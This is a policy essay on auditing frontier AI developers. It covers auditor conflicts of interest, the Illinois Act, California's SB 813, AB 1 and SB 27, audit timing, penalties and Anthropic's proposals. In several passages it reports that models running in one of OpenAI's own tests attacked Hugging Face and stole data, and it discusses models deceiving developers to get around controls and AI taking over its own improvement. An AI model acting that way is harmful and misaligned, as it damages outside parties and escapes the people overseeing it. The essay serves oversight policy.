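Testing and security companies are used to working to published standards. UL Solutions certifies products, and many firms test corporate networks or certify information security. According to Brundage and colleagues, these security audits are mature, but checks specific to AI, such as how well a developer protects its model weights, are far less developed. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether a model's safeguards can withstand attack. A company that a developer had already paid for such tests would be a poor choice to audit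 the results.

Government institutes do not need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Both have mainly tested models, which is a different job from checking a company's records against its framework. They also rely largely on developers' consent, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

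### The $400,000 in free credits

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it used free OpenAI model credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. A complete audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level might cost about that much. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the website of SB 813's author, presented the credits alongside the state's plan to designate auditors.

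If METR had been doing an Illinois audit, the ban on financial interests would probably not have covered the credits. METR held no stake in OpenAI and spent the credits on studying OpenAI's records, much as an accountant might use a client's office and computers. Even if the credits counted as payment, the Act allows payment that does not depend on the results. But an organization that regularly receives such gifts arguably has a financial interest in continuing to receive them. The Act does not define financial interest, so a court could accept either reading.

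METR depended more clearly on OpenAI for practical support. OpenAI at first let it process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. It also gave METR a version of its model without the cybersecurity filters that had been interfering with the work. METR wrote that it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI assistance. A less generous developer could have greatly slowed the work without formally refusing anything.

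SB 813 comes closer to addressing this. In GovBuddy's copy of the bill, California must consider whether an independent verification organization (IVO) has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading could exclude any auditor who has to use the developer's computers, including those with the deepest access. A more workable rule would require the audit contract to specify how much computing power the auditor gets and forbid the developer to reduce it.

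### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Readers can discount a conflicted opinion | The auditor still wants the next contract |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors cannot move straight to or from a job with the developer | Many of the few experts have worked for developers |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client | The next client can still pick a lenient firm |
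| Pooled fees | The developer does not pay the auditor directly | The developer can still shop around if it makes the choice |
| State assignment | Leniency no longer wins clients | Officials need to know who is competent |
| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors cannot do the work | A qualified auditor may still be lenient |
| Public registry | Outsiders can see who the auditors are | A listing does not show that their work is good |
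| PCAOB-style body | Inspectors review the audits and can punish bad ones | It needs scarce experts and political protection |

Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of a ban when its auditors were misreporting more than a quarter of their readings. Such rules may do some good, but they did not stop auditors from pleasing the factories that hired them. The new system added assignment of auditors, independent funding and repeat measurements. Research on PCAOB inspections also suggests that auditors are more careful when someone may review their work. Disclosure and cooling-off periods are cheap and worth having, but unlikely to be enough.

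Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund as sources of independent funding, but they recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence. Developers could easily afford a levy. Even for a developer earning only $500 million, the revenue threshold for the Illinois law, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4 percent of revenue.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, and Miles Brundage expects them to create demand for audits sooner than legislators might. "Insurance moves fast," he said in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. His institute has an interest in this because the AI Underwriting Company helps fund it. But insurers have little reason to pay for audits of the worst catastrophic risks, because a policy capped at $500 million costs them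 the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

California's two laws provide a registry, a form of accreditation and some rules on conflicts of interest. When officials decide whether to suspend an IVO, they must consider such conflicts, poor documentation, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. IVOs must report each year on funding changes that affect their independence. But developers will still choose and pay their auditors, and SB 813 does not require anyone to inspect the audits, so officials may learn of a bad audit only if someone complains.

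SB 813 also lets the assessed company pay an IVO at "reasonable market rates". That wording is meant to prevent excessive fees, but in Gujarat the market rate was too low to cover the measurements. A minimum amount of work or a minimum fee would be a better safeguard against cheap audits.

Developers could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest without waiting for legislators. A company could hire an auditor for three years, give up the right to dismiss it except for misconduct, and rule out a second term. The auditor would then have nothing to gain from that client by being lenient, though it might still hope to attract other clients that way.

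### Private auditors or government auditors?

The main argument for private auditors is expertise, since they can pay more and hire faster than a government agency. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405 gives the "limited resources and expertise of state government" as a reason to ensure that qualified private auditors are available. Several competing auditors could also specialize, and one could repeat another's work. Brundage and colleagues favor this model, with a public-interest body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

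A government auditor would not depend on developers for business. Legislators could authorize it to enter a developer's offices and demand records, as American nuclear inspectors can, and its staff could use classified information about weapons that a private firm might never see. The British institute's size suggests that a government willing to pay for technical staff can recruit them.

But government auditors would have their own conflicts of interest. A government that wants its companies to win an international race, or wants to use their models itself, may not welcome a finding that delays a release. Political leaders can also cut an auditor's budget or replace its managers, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. Private auditors would be less exposed to this pressure, but the public body supervising them would still face it.

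The strongest arrangement would probably have government specialists run the tests that require secret knowledge and private auditors examine the rest of the company. A public supervisor would assign those auditors, collect their fees from the developers and repeat part of their work. There would be only a handful of audits a year, so the supervisor could review every one, which the PCAOB cannot do.

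Such a supervisor would need fewer experts than an agency that did all the auditing itself, but without any experts, its reviews could be as weak as New York City's checks of audits of hiring tools.

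## When should audits happen, and what should follow from a bad one?

Illinois requires an audit once a year, but a developer can replace its best model several times in that period. An auditor who signed a report on Anthropic in January 2026 would not have seen at least four models that appeared before the next January audit. The public was using Claude Opus 4.6 by February, outside testers had Mythos 5 by July, and Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 followed before the end of the year. If some of these four used less than 10^26 operations, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did, the Illinois duties would not have covered them.

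The auditor's work adds to the delay. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, its auditor spends three months examining the previous calendar year, and the developer publishes the report 30 days later, the latest Illinois allows. On average, ten months would pass between a model's release and the published report, and the developer would have released three more models by then.

A yearly audit still suits some subjects, such as whether the head of safety can actually stop a launch, which probably won't change from one month to the next. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of things that change daily, such as a model's settings.

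### Alternatives to the yearly audit

Only an audit before release can change the decision to release, but the auditor then faces the same pressure to finish that internal safety teams face. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in about three weeks, but an audit at AAL-2 takes months. The shortage of qualified staff is a bigger obstacle than cost, and several developers might want the same people in the same month. Four AAL-1 audits a year would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million at the estimated prices, which is under half a percent of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers.

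A release audit also comes too late for anything that happens inside the company before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. An audit before heavy internal use would come earlier, but it is hard to say when such use begins, because it may grow from a few engineers to the whole research staff over several weeks. Legislators would need an observable trigger, such as the first day the model writes code for training its successor. Waiting for the audit would delay the company's research, which is where developers are competing hardest.

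In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one (Amodei, 2026). That would be long enough for a review like METR's and for the quicker AAL-1 audits, but probably too short for AAL-2.

Audits after incidents direct scarce experts to places where something has already gone wrong, but they depend on how an incident is defined. The Illinois General Assembly defined a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack that steals data and hurts nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. If legislators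 had used the same definition to trigger audits, the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI security incident of 2026, might not have triggered one. Companies would also have a reason not to classify borderline events as incidents. Speed matters too, because evidence disappears. By the time METR reached OpenAI, the company had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the agents.

Continuous monitoring would have worked best against the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where filters against biological weapons were off for about eleven months. A fault of that length could begin just after one yearly audit and end just before the next, and an auditor who tested only the current settings would miss it. An automatic check of which filters were running could have raised an alarm within a day if it had covered those platforms. But such a check can't assess whether the filters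 are good enough. That would require embedded evaluators, who cost more, add to the number of people with sensitive access, and may grow too close to the staff around them. American nuclear regulators move their resident inspectors every few years to reduce the risk of such closeness.

The three-speed arrangement seems the best of these options because each method covers a weakness in the others. If there are too few auditors to do all of it, a review before heavy internal use should probably take priority over a second review before release, because it would cover the months when only the company can see what the model does.

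### What Illinois penalizes

The mildest consequence of a bad audit is publication of the report, which works only if customers, investors or officials read it and act on it. A duty to correct the faults is stronger. The European Union imposes this duty on audited online platforms, but in Illinois the auditor only makes recommendations.

Illinois fines developers for skipping an audit or violating their own framework, but not for a bad audit result alone. If the auditor reports that the head of safety has too little authority, there may be no grounds to sue unless the framework promised that authority.

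The list of penalties also does not separately mention a developer that withholds documents from its auditor. It covers one that fails to have an audit performed "as required", so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary documents was not the audit the law required. That argument is reasonable, but a separate penalty for obstruction would be safer.

The fines could give a developer a financial reason to skip its audit. The fine for a first missed audit is at most $1 million, roughly the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. Suppose a developer expects its auditor to find ten breaches of its framework. If a court treated them as ten violations, the maximum fine would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other nine, or $28 million in total. Skipping the audit would still carry risks, because the missing report would be conspicuous, the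 attorney general could investigate anyway, and a second missed audit could cost $3 million. But a law that relies on audits to find violations should penalize skipping the audit more heavily than the violations themselves.

### Lawsuits, insurance and contracts

The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under other laws. Someone harmed by a model could therefore still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and would probably cite the published audit report as evidence.

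Under the final text of California's SB 813 on GovBuddy, a court can consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case for either side. A developer could cite it as a sign of care, while an injured person could point out that the auditor never tested the feature that caused the harm. The law also creates no liability solely for failing to meet one of these standards.

The early draft would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. That would have been hard on plaintiffs, because the developer holds most of the evidence about a model's safety. The developer would also have chosen and paid its certifier, so it could have shopped for legal protection. The final wording suits an audit of compliance controls, because a company can have sound controls and still release a carelessly designed product.

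The weaker clause discourages voluntary audits, because a careful developer gets little in return for one and a careless developer risks creating evidence that plaintiffs could use against it. A middle course would be to grant the presumption only when the state assigned the auditor and the audit tested the safeguard in dispute.

Insurers and customers can respond to a bad audit without waiting for a court. An insurer could raise its price or refuse cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to be explicitly insured against those risks. They also want public buyers to require audits, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defense. Losing a large government contract would cost a developer more than any Illinois fine. But a government that badly wants a model may be more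 willing to overlook a poor audit of it.

### California's power to stop a model

The strongest consequence of a bad audit is an order to stop. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that would give state officials this power in some form. To become law, both would need the approval of the legislature and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

AB 1 would amend SB 53, California's disclosure law. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, points out that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The public has depended largely on what companies chose to disclose. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

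Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Their continuing scrutiny would replace a yearly audit by a firm the developer chooses.

California's Office of Emergency Services could then issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. These could include suspending a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Evaluators would examine the company and officials would decide whether to stop it, which is sensible because private evaluators have no public authority to shut anything down. But the usefulness of an evaluator's warning would then depend on how well officials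 could understand it quickly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical faults. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk, and would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the figure the European Union uses. The lower threshold would close much of the gap that Anthropic's smaller but very capable models exposed.

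Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes further. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power a company uses for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

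Computing power is well suited to auditing because machines can meter it and auditors can check the total against electricity bills and chip purchases. Dividing it into safety work and other work is much less reliable. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests both reduces risk and improves the product, so a company under a cap would have good reason to count it as safety work. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 because he thinks there is little time left, and writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier. He also notes that an OpenAI employee known online as Roon has doubts about limits based on shares of computing power.

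### Three versions of Anthropic's position

Anthropic has published or circulated three sets of ideas for federal law in six months, and they treat auditors differently.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a framework under which frontier developers would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* adds that the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the government could block risky models.

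The second was a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained and published in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a license and that the government would have to convince a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), some critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms set an acceptable number of deaths.

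That accusation is a little unfair, because Illinois legislators use almost the same numbers to define catastrophic risk. But they use them to decide which dangers a company must plan for, while the draft uses them to decide when the government may act, which comes much later. An auditor might find that a filter fails one time in ten or that nobody ran an important test. Neither finding proves that a catastrophe is imminent, so even an excellent audit would rarely give the government enough evidence to block a model.

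Amodei said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

In the third version, the November essay, Amodei sets out five principles. Developers would assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. Limits on speed would keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and the whole field would advance at a controlled pace. Amodei lists auditing and embedded evaluators separately, so he evidently does not think one can replace the other. He would let the government block risky training, but considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. This voluntary arrangement is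 useful as a trial, but the company can end it.

| Law or proposal | Who would examine the developer | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | An auditor the developer hires each year | Fines for the breaches an auditor finds |
| California SB 813 | An auditor the developer may choose to hire | Evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1 | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state | Orders to suspend training, use or release |
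| California SB 27 | Independent evaluators who verify monthly reports | Limits on research computing and internal use |
| Anthropic's June framework | At least one evaluator, under a rating and assignment system | Government power to block risky models |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who need no license | Blocking, if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's November plan | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Government power to block risky training |

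### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state rules by passing a federal law that preempts them. According to Newsweek, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft with support from both parties, would for three years after enactment preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the preemption would last until mid-2030 and could cover the first three audit years in Illinois.

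Whether the draft would cover the Illinois audit depends on what "development" means. A duty to publish a framework and have an auditor check it could count as regulating development, or only as regulating what a company discloses about it. The draft seems more likely to cover AB 1's checks before internal use and SB 27's limits on research computing. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposals on testing and control.

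The Illinois legislators accept federal rules in place of the state's only if those rules include comparable audits, but Congress could preempt state law without meeting that condition. If the federal law did not require audits, the states' auditors could lose their mandate before publishing a report. In its June framework, Anthropic argued that Congress should replace state law only with rules at least as strict. That is a fair test, and for auditing it would require a federal audit at least as demanding as Illinois's.

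The prospects for AI legislation are uncertain. Democrats, whose leaders have called for it, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### When penalties encourage concealment

If a bad audit has no consequences, a company can publish the report and continue as before. But heavy penalties give the company more reason to hide problems from the auditor, and the auditor more reason to describe them gently. New York employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private. METR admitted that fear of discouraging other developers had affected some of its drafting, even though it was not deciding whether OpenAI should face a penalty.

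Suppose admitting a fault would cost a developer $21 million in fines and delay. If the auditor had a 10 percent chance of discovering the fault anyway, concealing it would be cheaper unless getting caught cost more than $210 million ($21 million ÷ 0.1). With a 50 percent chance of discovery, that threshold would fall to $42 million. Illinois's maximum fine for a false statement is far below either figure, so a developer thinking only about money would often conceal the fault. Reputation, whistleblowers and conscience all discourage concealment, but legislators shouldn't have to rely on them.

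Legislators can improve these odds by penalizing concealment much more heavily than the fault itself, and by giving auditors enough access to find more. Raising only the penalty for the fault makes matters worse, because companies then face a larger penalty for reporting it honestly. A company that reports a missed test and repeats it promptly should face little or no penalty, while one that deletes the log should face a severe one.

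California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, recently sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had voluntarily opened its records to METR and published its own account. Whatever evidence the suit relies on, lawyers at other developers could conclude that inviting investigators in is risky. That is a good argument for making access compulsory, since companies then couldn't refuse an audit. Dropping the suit would be a poor response, because an exemption for anyone who cooperates would let a company gain immunity by inviting METR in.

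Different remedies are needed for auditors' temptation to soften their findings. If the state assigns auditors, as in AB 1, they don't have to fear losing the client. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, and a formal chance for companies to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Auditors would also find it easier to be blunt if they only reported what they found and officials chose the penalty. If an adverse finding automatically shut down a multibillion-dollar product, auditors would hesitate in doubtful cases, much as accountants hesitate to warn that a bank may fail.

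Orders to stop should therefore depend on conditions that legislators or regulators set in advance, as Brazil did with its minimum safety factor for dams. Officials will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and other customers that rely on a model, so courts need a way to review it. But Anthropic's October draft would require proof in court of an imminent catastrophe before an order could be issued, and few auditors could help provide that proof. A short suspension that expired unless a judge extended it would let officials act on a serious finding while limiting the damage if the finding was wrong.
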